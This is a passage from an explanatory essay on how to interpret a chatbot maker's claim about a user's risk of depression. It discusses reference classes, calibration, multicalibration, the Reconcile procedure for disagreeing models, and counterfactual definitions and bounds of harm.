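*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a problem. According to the paper, every probability comes from a prediction method that combines an abstraction, which keeps some features of a situation and drops the rest, with a predictor, which turns the abstraction into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors treated her as a woman with a certain mutation, and their predictor was in effect a look-up table. Even the standard roulette odds depend on an abstraction, because they ignore how the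 wheel is spinning. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took some of the wheel's motion into account and predicted results better than those odds.

If probabilities are constructed like this, there are no true ones to find, and the question is what makes some of them useful. The paper's answer is calibration on a finite set of cases, where the forecasts add up to the number of events:

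p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d,

with each y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The paper illustrates the benefit with umbrellas. Suppose that getting wet costs 3 points and carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1, so that an umbrella is worth carrying when the probability of rain is above 25%. Over 100 days the forecast is 10% on fifty days and 60% on the other fifty. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 60% days expects to lose 15 points on the first fifty days and 20 on the rest. If five of the first fifty and thirty of the rest turn out wet, she loses exactly 35 points, whichever days they are. Always carrying the umbrella would have cost her 65 points, and never carrying it 105.

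This improves on Dawid's argument in that it needs no infinite sequence. It also explains why someone might not care that the reference class is ambiguous. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, so the paper recommends choosing one that promises calibration on the sets of interest.

This is good advice for the maker. To decide how many counsellors to hire, a maker needs to know how many users will become depressed, but not which ones. But Dana has only one year at stake, and a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can't be exactly calibrated on a single case. The paper concedes that someone choosing a treatment for breast cancer faces this difficulty, because they make too few decisions to expect calibration across them. It replies that a method's good record still gives some reason to trust it in a single case, and that caution may make sense when the stakes are high.

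How strongly a record of past forecasts supports a new one depends on the size of the probability being forecast. The paper proves that if a method's forecasts are 20 points too high on average across a whole population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would show an average error below 5 points. That is reassuring for forecasts of rain, but an error of 5 points is enormous for a claim of "below 1%". Reducing the gap between the average error in the sample and in the population to half a point, with the same confidence, would require about 440,000 cases under this bound, although bounds designed for rare events would require fewer. These bounds assume that the past cases are a fair sample of the ones to come.

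Dana could try to enlarge the set by pooling this decision with others in her life, such as those about medicines or cars. The paper shows that if several methods are each calibrated, most large subsets of their pooled forecasts will be approximately calibrated too. But its argument about total costs requires calibration among outcomes that matter equally to her, and few people face hundreds of decisions with as much at stake as a year of depression.

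The advice also doesn't determine which method to use when several are calibrated on the same set. Each of Stern's nine ways of sorting six patients forecasts three events in total, and three occur. A doctor interested in the six as a group can use any of them, but each patient's forecast depends on which one the doctor uses. The doctor could require calibration on more sets, and multicalibration requires it on a great many at once. Requiring it on every possible set would leave only perfect forecasts of 0 and 1.

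Under the paper's approach, someone still has to choose the sets on which the forecasts should be right, so the reference class problem remains in a different form. This is some progress, because people can argue about that choice by appealing to the forecasts' purpose, whereas the question of which group is really Dana's may have no answer.

### What Dana's 1% means

On this view, the maker's claim means that its method, given only that Dana uses the chatbot, puts the probability that she has an episode of depression in the next twelve months below 1%. Outsiders could test the method by comparing its forecasts with outcomes across many users, including any subset they can pick out with the same information, but they couldn't test it on Dana alone.

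The maker may also know that Dana lives alone. It could leave that fact out of the information base and tell her 0.8%, or include it and tell her 12%. Either figure would be correct relative to the information used, and a company selling a chatbot has a reason to prefer the lower one.

Dawid discusses the choice of information through Cain, an imaginary prisoner applying for parole. Dawid would use everything known about Cain to work out the odds at which to bet that Cain will be violent. Other people would have reason to respect those odds if Dawid's earlier forecasts had passed calibration tests. But more detailed information makes valid forecasts harder, and experts who judge cases in great detail are often much more confident than their record justifies. Dawid therefore thinks it may be worth restricting the information to a few simple characteristics, and suggests that a statute could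 specify them. A prisoner could then appeal by arguing that the assessment had left out something relevant to his case, but he would have to show that it mattered. If Dana appealed in the same way, she would have to show that living alone makes depression more likely among the chatbot's users, but the maker holds the records she would need.

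## Whether predicting for many people removes the arbitrariness

A chatbot maker runs the same model on all its users. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that predicting for so many people makes numbers like Dana's less arbitrary. They accept that data can't settle which of two forecasts is right for one person. But if two models give very different forecasts for a large share of a population, at least one of them must be wrong on average about a large group of people, and data on that group will show which. The maker can then correct the faulty model and look for further disagreements.

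If this is right, the maker will never have to choose between two models that are equally good, can't be improved, and disagree about a large share of its users. Dana could still object that her number is arbitrary, but she couldn't say the same of most other people's numbers.

### Calibration in many groups at once

The argument builds on multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination. Suppose a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage, and 30% of the people in a poor district would repay. If the bank gave everyone in the district a forecast of 30%, its forecasts would be calibrated there, but it would refuse residents who were almost certain to repay along with the rest.

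Calibration in every possible subgroup would prevent this, but one such subgroup consists of exactly the people who will repay, so the bank would need perfect foresight. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only in a stated collection of groups. Each group must be fairly large, and the recorded data must show who is in it. Forecasts are multicalibrated if the average forecast matches the observed frequency, up to a small error, in every group in the collection. The groups can overlap, and the forecasts can help define them, as in "women to whom the model gives 10%".

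The collection can include millions of groups. With 100 yes-or-no traits, there are about 63 million ways to define a group by four of them. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to 63 million less than triples it. The amount grows much faster as the groups get smaller or the permitted error shrinks.

Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a group that did worse than the model predicted, such as the users who became depressed. The model may have left out something relevant about them, or they may have been unlucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require a model's predictions to be accurate for every group that someone could have identified beforehand with a limited amount of computing, but not for other groups.

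Multicalibration removes part of the reference class problem. The maker no longer has to choose between the 3% rate for users in their thirties and the 12% rate for users who live alone, because one set of forecasts can average 3% across the first group and 12% across the second. But these averages don't settle what to tell Dana, who belongs to both groups.

Dwork and colleagues treat individual forecasts as instructions for simulating outcomes, so that a user with a forecast of 5% becomes depressed in 5% of simulations. This reading is available even when every user's record is unique and a forecast therefore can't be the frequency among people with the same record. The forecasts satisfy outcome indistinguishability if no test in a stated collection can distinguish simulated outcomes from real ones, except by a small margin. In their example, a medical board receives patients' files with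 five-year outcomes and has to say whether the outcomes are real or simulated. If the board also sees each patient's forecast, passing its tests is equivalent to multicalibration on a closely related collection of groups. Stricter versions let the board query the model about other patients or read its code. On this reading, Dana's 5% is part of a model that the permitted tests can't refute.

### Using disagreement to correct the models

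Two models can be multicalibrated on the same groups and still differ in their predictions for every person. Suppose another chatbot has 4,000 users, 1,000 in each row of this table.

| Users | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast | Became depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| Men aged 40 or over | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| Women aged 40 or over | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Men under 40 | 2% | 10% | 3% |

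Both models forecast 6% on average for women, for men, for younger users and for older users, and 6% of each group became depressed. If those are the only groups on the list, both models pass, although their forecasts differ by 8 percentage points for every user. A longer list could include a group for which model B fails, but Roth and colleagues note that even models consistent with the outcomes in a large collection of groups can disagree about many people.

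Their procedure, Reconcile, uses the disagreement to find a new group to check. It has four steps.

1. Find everyone whose two forecasts differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Split these people into those for whom model A's forecast is higher and those for whom model B's is higher.
3. Compare each model's average forecast with the observed frequency on each side, and pick the model and side with the greatest error, taking the size of the group into account.
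4. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone on that side by the same amount, so that their average matches the observed frequency. Then start again.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the models disagree about everyone in the table. For younger women and older men, model A forecasts 10% and model B forecasts 2%. They can't both be right about the average in that group, and the observed frequency is 9%, so model B's forecasts there rise by 7 points, from 2% to 9%. In the next round, model B's forecasts for the other 2,000 users fall by 7 points, from 10% to 3%. The models are now within a point of each other for everybody. A woman under 40 who had forecasts of 10% and 2% now has 10% and 9%.

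The split in the second step matters because the two models have the same average forecast across all 4,000 users, so checking everyone in dispute together would reveal nothing wrong. But on one side of the split, one model's forecast is always higher by more than the tolerance, so the averages there must differ.

To show that the process stops, Roth and colleagues use the squared error, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², with the outcome again scored 1 or 0. Suppose a group makes up a share μ of the population, and its observed frequency exceeds the model's average forecast by Δ. Adding Δ to each forecast in the group lowers the squared error there by

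2Δ × (average outcome − average forecast) − Δ² = 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ²,

and therefore lowers the squared error for the whole population by μΔ². (If the forecasts are too high, Δ is negative and the result is the same.) Each correction in the example lowers model B's squared error by 0.5 × 0.07², or 0.00245.

Suppose that two models differ by more than ε for a share α of the population. One of the models gives the higher forecast for at least half of these people, who make up at least α/2 of the population. The two models' average forecasts for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one is wrong by at least ε/2. Correcting it lowers that model's squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and they can end only when the models differ by more than ε for less than α of the population. Unlike Dawid's agreement result, which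 needed an endless sequence of cases, this one works with a finite number.

Roth and Tolbert estimate what the procedure requires. In their example, both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and the aim is agreement within 0.05 on 95% of people, with 95% confidence. If E is the starting squared error and ε is the tolerance, the number of rounds scales as E/ε³, which is 800. The number of people with known outcomes scales as

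√E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure, here 0.05. This gives about 34,000 people, which is realistic for a large company.

These figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. The 2023 theorem by Roth and colleagues includes them. With the same tolerance and squared error, the theorem allows for up to 25,600 rounds, and guaranteeing agreement on 90% of the population would take roughly a billion people. The theorem's proof is less efficient, and both sets of figures are for the worst case.

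The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how detailed each person's record is. Roth and colleagues say it would stay the same even if the records included the position of every molecule in a person's body. This is an advantage over looking for people who match Dana, because each added trait shrinks the matching group. Reconcile needs only large groups on which two models disagree, and the people in them don't have to resemble Dana closely.

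### When the harm is rare

A tolerance of 0.05 is too loose to check a claim of "below 1%", because forecasts of 0.8% and 5% would count as agreeing. Also, if 8 users in every 1,000 become depressed, all 8 could be among the 50 about whom the models may still disagree.

Suppose instead that a harm affects about one user in 1,000. A model that predicts 0.1% for everyone has a squared error of about 0.001. A tolerance of 0.001 is not strict here, because forecasts of 0.1% and 0.2% count as the same. Roth and Tolbert don't work through such a case, but using 0.001 for both the squared error and the tolerance in their formula, and again ignoring constants, gives about 3 billion people with known outcomes, more than a third of the world's population. The number of rounds rises to about a million.

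The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, and a method designed for rare events should need less, though still a lot. Telling with 95% confidence whether a group's rate is 0.1% or 0.2% takes about 16,000 members. At this tolerance, Reconcile may have to check groups that contain only 0.05% of users, so a single check could require following more than 30 million users. The maker could reduce this to about 640,000 by letting the models disagree about 5% of users, but that 5% is 50 times as many people as the harm affects.

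The theorem gives no guarantee about the people on whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among this last 1%, and concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that because such people are few, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or act on whichever forecast favours them. A parole board might manage this. A chatbot maker with 100 million users would have a million people in Kasey's position, too many for experts to review, but it could easily show a warning to anyone for whom either model gives a high risk.

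Agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right about everyone else, either. If both models give every user 0.8%, there is no disagreement to start from, even if a nurse could have identified the eight users in 1,000 who would become depressed. Roth and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which they call a contestable model. Anyone can challenge such a model by describing a group whose average forecast they think is wrong. The maker checks the challenge against data it has set aside, and has to correct the model if the group and the error are both large enough. The maker can use the same data to check a very large number of challenges. The nurse could use this to get the forecasts raised for users who show the signs she looks for, but Dana couldn't challenge her own forecast, because a group of one is too small.

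### Disagreement and reconciliation in practice

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement among equally accurate models, such as the two intensive care models that Stern cites. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that it can arise even when the models learn from the same data, because many training methods involve random steps. How serious it looks depends on the measure. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) studied models that forecast how quantities change over time. On most datasets, at almost every point, at least one pair of near-optimal models differed by more than half of the best model's typical error. On average, a single pair differed by that much at slightly under half of the points.

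The choice between the worst pair and a typical pair matters in criminal justice too. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that having many good models needn't produce much disagreement about individuals, because the models' predictions may largely overlap. It also recommends looking at where the disagreements fall. If a board denies parole when the predicted risk of reoffending exceeds 50%, forecasts of 10% and 20% lead to the same decision, but forecasts of 45% and 55% lead to different ones. When forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, the board could give the prisoner the benefit of the doubt.

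These disagreements don't contradict Roth and colleagues' theorem. Developers usually look for the best model of a particular kind, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and several models of that kind may be equally good. Reconcile's corrections can produce a model that isn't of any standard kind, so the corrected model can be better than all of them.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the first tests of the procedure. They used five public datasets on income, credit, crime and similar outcomes, and built pairs of models with similar accuracy whose forecasts differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. In 4,517 runs, Reconcile never took more than seven rounds, although the theorem's limits for these cases ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly every run, the share of people with forecasts more than 20 points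 apart fell to zero. Accuracy generally improved as well. (Behzad and colleagues also adapted the procedure to estimates of treatment effects.)

This is good evidence that the procedure is fast, but 20 points is a wide tolerance. Forecasts of 1% and 15% for the same person would count as agreement throughout.

Behzad and colleagues also used Reconcile to combine more than two models, one after another, and found that the order affects the result. On a dataset about income, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. So a user's forecast could depend on which models the maker happened to compare first. The maker could reconcile the two results, but would have to do so again if a third order gave another answer.

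They also prove that if one model is accurate about a minority group, reconciliation will make the other model nearly as accurate about it. The proof requires the group's share of the population to be at least √(4ε + 3α). With the tolerances in their experiments, this minimum is 97%, so the guarantee covers no minority. For it to cover a group with 8.4% of users, both tolerances would have to be 0.001. In an experiment that gave one model random forecasts for a minority, reconciliation repaired most of the damage, but the theorem doesn't explain that result because the group was too small.

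Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, used a stricter tolerance of 5 points. For each of four datasets, they kept the 25 best models and repeatedly corrected the pairs that disagreed most. The proportion of forecasts more than 5 points apart fell by between 91% and 99.8%, depending on the dataset, with little change in accuracy. Part of this agreement comes from the design of the corrections, which move a model towards both the observed outcomes and the average forecast of all 25 models. The models would therefore come closer together even if that average were wrong.

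Haghighat and colleagues therefore also checked each forecast against the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in a separate sample. By this measure, reconciliation improved the fit by only 1% to 5%. They conclude that bringing models into agreement needn't remove errors the models share. The conclusion is sound, but the measure is poor evidence for it. It uses the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which favors overconfident forecasts. In a group where 9% become depressed, forecasting 9% for everyone gives an average gap of 0.16, while forecasting zero gives only 0.09.

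Another of their techniques would be dangerous in a study of harm. Before reconciling the models, they sometimes change the recorded outcomes of people for whom the good models' predictions are badly wrong, on the grounds that these outliers make forecasts unstable. In data on chatbot users, some of those outliers would be people who came to harm although every model had put their risk near zero. Changing their outcomes would make the models agree by erasing the harm that anyone claiming the chatbot is safe most needs to explain.

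### One hundred patients and 59,400 models

The ovarian tumour experiment by Barreñada and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, because its models' predictions continued to differ however much data the models were trained on. The experiment started with 1,122 patients who had surgery at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, 100 of whom the researchers set aside for testing. Each model used the patient's age, the level of the blood marker CA125 and four features of the tumour, such as its size. To study large training sets, the researchers generated 100,000 artificial patients for each of three hospitals, with statistical properties like those of the hospital's real patients.

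They then varied the choices a research team has to make. They used 33 ways of building the model, six ways of measuring tumours and handling missing blood results, and training data from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. For each of the 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios, they drew 100 random training samples, which gave the 59,400 models. They did this for training sample sizes of 400, 2,000 and 10,000.

The table shows the results for 10,000 training cases. The second column gives the width of the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients. The third shows how often a model would lead to a different decision from most of the others if doctors operated whenever the risk was at least 10%. The rows for the random sample, measurement and hospital use logistic regression, the researchers' preferred type of model.

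| What varied | Average range of a patient's risk | Models that disagree with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| Random training sample only | 0.04 | 1% |
| Way of building the model | 0.18 | 5% |
| Measurement and missing data | 0.09 | 4% |
| Hospital supplying the data | 0.11 | 8% |
| Everything | 0.39 | 11% |

A larger training sample narrowed the range of estimates much less when everything varied than when only the sample did. The average range fell only from 0.46 with 400 cases to 0.39 with 10,000, and one patient's estimates still covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1.

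Accuracy across the population hardly changed. Given one patient with cancer and one without, the average model assigned the higher risk to the patient with cancer about 93% of the time, whether only the sample varied or everything did. Individual models ranged more widely, from 83% to 98%, when everything varied, so some of the disagreement came from models that were less accurate.

Some of the choices also make the spread look larger than it would be among careful researchers. A few models recorded each continuous measurement, such as age, only as above or below the median, which statisticians generally advise against. One way of filling in missing CA125 values depended on whether the tumour had turned out to be malignant, which a doctor deciding whether to operate couldn't know. Malignancy was also common, at 37% of the Leuven patients, and estimates of a rare event would have had less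 room to vary. On the other hand, all the models' predictors came from the same set of six, so the experiment largely leaves out the disagreement that comes from describing patients by different traits, the usual source of the reference class problem. Overall, Barreñada and colleagues think they probably underestimated the uncertainty.

The theorem by Roth and colleagues assumes that everyone comes from one population and that both models use the same records, whereas the experiment by Barreñada and colleagues varied the population and the method of measurement.

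The theorem applies where only the way of building the model varies. Reconcile could therefore reduce disagreement like the average range of 0.18, given new patients from Leuven whose data neither model had used. Finding enough of them could be hard, because the Leuven dataset covers surgery between 1999 and 2015, and collecting 34,000 patients at the same rate would take almost 500 years. A hospital might manage with far fewer, since one of Haghighat and colleagues' datasets left only about 1,200 people for making corrections.

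Differences in measurement can sometimes be fixed too. If one model uses a tumour's diameter and another its volume, a hospital can record both for its new patients and compare the models on the same people. Unless a hospital records both, nobody can run the two models on the same patient to find out where they disagree.

Differences between hospitals are harder to resolve. In the artificial training data, 23% of tumours were malignant in Malmö and 50% in Rome. Two models, one from each city, could each be accurate for their own city's patients and still give the same woman different risks. One model might predict better on new data from Leuven, and the other on new data from Rome. Someone has to decide which population the woman belongs to before Reconcile can start. If she lives in Malmö and has her operation in Rome, that decision is the reference class problem again.

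For the chatbot, the population is the users whose outcomes the maker learns. If the maker relies on a survey, agreement on 95% of people means agreement on 95% of the kind of people who answer surveys, and users who are becoming depressed may be less likely to answer.

The population also changes over time. A forecast about the next twelve months takes twelve months to check, and the maker may update the chatbot several times in that period. The corrected forecasts would then describe the risks of a version that Dana no longer uses.

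## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened to the same person

Dana might have become depressed without the chatbot, so even a perfect forecast that she will become depressed this year would not show that the chatbot harms her. Under the most widely discussed definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. In potential-outcomes notation, the chatbot harms Dana if she would stay well without it, Y(0) = 1, but would become depressed with it, Y(1) = 0.

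Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, support this account with an example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The table shows what happens to 100 patients if each treatment's effect doesn't depend on whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

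| Treatment | Recover either way | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Under both treatments, 80 patients recover and 20 die. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived if their doctor had done nothing, whereas everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Equal recovery rates can't explain that preference, but it can be explained by comparing what happened to the patients with what would have happened to them without treatment.

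Treatment 2 also saves ten more people than treatment 1, so the preference makes sense only if killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Dawid and the statistician Stephen Senn reject this way of making decisions in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023).

### Systems that ignore harm

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a formula that an AI system could use. Suppose the system takes action a in circumstances x, and outcome y follows. Let ā be a default action used for comparison, and let U measure how good a result is for the user. The harm is then

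h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum covers every outcome y* that could have followed the default action. The maximum removes the cases in which the default would have been no better. Averaging h over the outcomes that might follow an action gives its expected harm. If a patient can only live or die, this is the probability that she would live under the default and die under the action, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

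Expected benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average gain over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2), so a system that maximises average recovery ranks them equally. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the system's score, where λ is the extra weight given to harm, so that treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero.

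Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. An assistant that penalises variability in the return never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and may shrink or cancel the investment instead. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, doesn't count losses she would have suffered anyway as harm it caused, and it never reduces her expected return.

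Their most general theorem covers systems whose objective depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as standard training objectives do. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has less expected harm and is at least as good for the user on average. Suppose the user cares about outcomes and the system has at least two options besides the default. Then, for any objective of this kind, the environment can change so that pursuing the objective can lead to a strictly harmful action. Retraining in the new environment doesn't remove the problem.

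The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. The result is also weaker for a system that maximises its user's own average utility. No alternative is better on average than the action such a system picks, so that action can be strictly harmful only if another action ties with it, as the two treatments do.

The remedy also requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same person. Richens and colleagues applied it to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data. They found that lowering the dose from the one with the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. But the 90% depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which the trials couldn't test. Outsiders also can't infer what an AI system's own model implies about harm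 from its behaviour alone, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose Dana becomes depressed while using the chatbot, and would also have become depressed with nothing in its place. She would have stayed well with a rival chatbot that ended every conversation after half an hour, or with a weekly call from a human adviser. The chatbot then harmed her compared with the rival or the adviser, but not compared with nothing. Whether it harmed her is therefore not a definite question until we name the alternative.

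Richens and colleagues accept this and make the default action part of every question about harm. A doctor who leaves a patient untreated, against clinical guidelines, may harm her, because the natural default is the recommended treatment. A passing stranger who does nothing fails to help her but doesn't harm her, because doing nothing is the default for strangers. Richens and colleagues let whoever uses their formula choose the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage.

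Being free to choose the default is an advantage only if the person choosing it has no stake in whether harm is found. If the action taken is the default, its harm is zero by definition. A maker who persuaded a regulator to treat the current version of its chatbot as the default could never be found to have harmed anyone with that version. A maker who compared the chatbot with no chatbot at all would escape blame for leaving out an inexpensive safety feature, as long as users did no worse than they would have without the chatbot.

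### When something else would have done the same damage

Some problems remain even after the baseline is fixed. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. On the simple account, then, the heart attack didn't harm him, which seems wrong. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one cause acts before another can produce the same result.

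Similarly, suppose late-night conversations with the chatbot wreck Dana's sleep and she becomes depressed in March, but losing her job in April would have made her depressed anyway. She would have a depressive episode that year with or without the chatbot, so her individual treatment effect is zero.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) repair the account by replacing the simple comparison with a more refined test of causation. The test lets us hold some facts about what actually happened fixed while we imagine that the cause was absent. Batman was already dead, so the cannonball didn't kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

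Beckers and colleagues also introduce a default utility, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than the outcome it is contrasted with. This helps to separate harming from failing to benefit. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he does not harm Robin, who would have been better off with the gift but had no reason to expect it. A customer who leaves no tip may harm an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects them. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), makes the amount of harm depend on the default utility too.

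Beckers and colleagues' main example is an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its path. A collision is 8 seconds away, but the system assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react. It steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If being uninjured is the default, the car harmed Bob, because hitting the fence caused his injury. But Beckers and colleagues say that a car *strictly* harms someone only when the alternative would have been no worse for him, so this car did not strictly harm Bob. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him. So even after the default is settled, there can still be a dispute about which options the car had to compare with what it did.

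Richens and colleagues object that the refined test finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills him. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The refined test lets us imagine a rescue attempt while still assuming that the second sharpshooter doesn't fire. In that imagined case the soldier lives, so the test counts the officer's inaction as harming him, even though no decision by the officer could have saved him. Richens and colleagues prefer to choose which causal routes to count in each case. Beckers and colleagues reply that this gives the person making the choice too much freedom.

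Both repairs still require knowing what would have happened otherwise. The statistical work on harm uses the simple comparison, so its counts of people harmed leave out someone like Dana in the job-loss example.

### What a perfect experiment leaves open

With a yes-or-no outcome, expected harm in a population is the fraction of people harmed, which even a trial of unlimited size usually can't determine. Kallus proves that a trial can determine it if and only if, for almost every combination of recorded traits, everyone with those traits would have the same outcome with the chatbot or everyone would have the same outcome without it. For example, if all users with Dana's recorded traits would stay well without the chatbot, then it harmed every one of them who becomes depressed with it. In practice, recorded traits almost never predict outcomes this perfectly.

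The data still restrict the answer. Among people who share certain traits, let μ₀ be the proportion who stay well without the chatbot and μ₁ the proportion who stay well with it. Everyone the chatbot harms would stay well without it, so the fraction harmed can't exceed μ₀. All of them also become depressed with it, so the fraction can't exceed 1 − μ₁ either. And if fewer people stay well with the chatbot than without it, it must harm at least enough people to account for the drop. Therefore

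max{0, μ₀ − μ₁} ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min{μ₀, 1 − μ₁}.

Averaging these limits over all the groups gives limits for the population. Kallus shows that they are the narrowest that the data allow.

Suppose a very large trial finds that 90% of people stay well without the chatbot and 92% with it. The fraction harmed is then between 0% and 8%. The chatbot could protect 2% of people and harm nobody, or protect 10% and harm 8%. Enrolling more people would not narrow this range, because the range doesn't come from sampling error.

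Recording people's ages might narrow it. In this table, half of the participants are under 30 and half are 30 or over.

| Participants | Well without the chatbot | Well with the chatbot | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 95% | 90% | 5% to 10% |
| 30 or over | 85% | 94% | 0% to 6% |
| Everyone | 90% | 92% | 2.5% to 8% |

The chatbot improves the average outcome, yet it must harm at least one person in forty. The upper limit on the share harmed stays at 8% because in each age group the limit is the share who become depressed with the chatbot, and those shares average 8%.

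The maker could offer the chatbot only to people aged 30 or over, since they do better with it on average. The data would then be compatible with everyone having the better option for them, but also with up to 5.5% of the population having the wrong one: up to 5% of younger people would be missing out on a chatbot that would have kept them well, and up to 6% of older people would be using one that harms them.

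Dana is 34, so her range is 0% to 6%. The maker can't narrow it to a single number, however many trials of this kind it runs. The range also depends on which traits the trial records, which is the reference class problem again, applied to ranges instead of rates. Suppose a tenth of the participants aged 30 or over live alone, and that 80% of those stay well without the chatbot and 75% with it. Dana lives alone, so once the trial records this trait, her range becomes 5% to 25%, almost entirely above the old one. Recording more traits can never widen the range for the whole population, but it can move or widen the range for one person.

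The share of people harmed also depends on the baseline. If 95% of people would stay well with a human adviser and 92% with the chatbot, then the chatbot harms between 3% and 8% of people compared with the adviser. If its maker's trial compared the chatbot only with no help, the maker could still truthfully report that the results were compatible with no harm to anyone.

### Adding what people choose for themselves

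*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) narrows such ranges by combining a trial with a survey of people who choose for themselves whether to be treated. In its invented example, 49% of both men and women in a trial survive a deadly disease with a drug, and 21% survive without it. Based on the trial alone, the drug could kill anywhere from 0% to 21% of either sex. In the survey, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug.

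In the survey, 70 of every 100 men took the drug, and 49 of them survived. The other 30 avoided it, and 21 of them survived. The trial showed that only 21 of the 100 would survive if nobody took the drug. The 21 surviving avoiders already make up that total, so every man who took the drug would have died without it, and the drug saved the 49 who survived. The trial also showed that 49 would survive if everyone took the drug. The 49 surviving takers already make up that total, so every avoider would have died with the drug. It would have killed the 21 who survived without it, and the other nine died anyway. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

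Among 100 women, 70 take the drug, and about 19 of them survive. Of the 30 who avoid it, 21 survive. The trial showed that 49 would survive if everyone took the drug. Since 19 of those 49 are women who took it, the other 30 must be the women who avoided it, all of whom would have survived with the drug. The drug would kill none of the women and save 28% of them.

Mueller and Pearl chose these figures to give exact answers, and they acknowledge that real data would usually give a range. By Kallus's theorem, the answers are exact because one of the two outcomes is certain once we know what a person would choose. Every man who takes the drug would die without it, and every man who avoids it would die with it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, quote Dawid and Senn's description of such certainty as "a most unusual state of affairs".

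Less extreme data can still narrow the range. In the earlier trial, 90% stay well without the chatbot and 92% with it. Suppose that half of people would choose to use it, and a survey finds that 98% of those who choose it and 96% of those who avoid it stay well. To match the trial's overall figures, 84% of the choosers would have to stay well without the chatbot and 86% of the avoiders with it. The fraction harmed is then 0% to 2% among choosers and 10% to 14% among avoiders, or 5% to 8% overall. Dana chose the chatbot, so the upper limit on the fraction harmed among people like her falls to 2%.

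The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, although trials recruit by strict health criteria. It also assumes that a person's outcome with the chatbot is the same whether she chose it or a researcher assigned it, which statisticians call consistency. Mueller and Pearl note that clinical experts rarely rely on consistency, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that affect patients' responses. The assumption seems particularly doubtful for companion chatbots, since someone who wants company may get more from one than someone told to talk to it. If assignment lowered the share of choosers who stay well with the chatbot from 98% to 94%, the avoiders' share in the trial would have to be 90% instead of 86%, and the minimum fraction harmed would fall from 5% to 3%.

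### Narrower ranges from stronger assumptions

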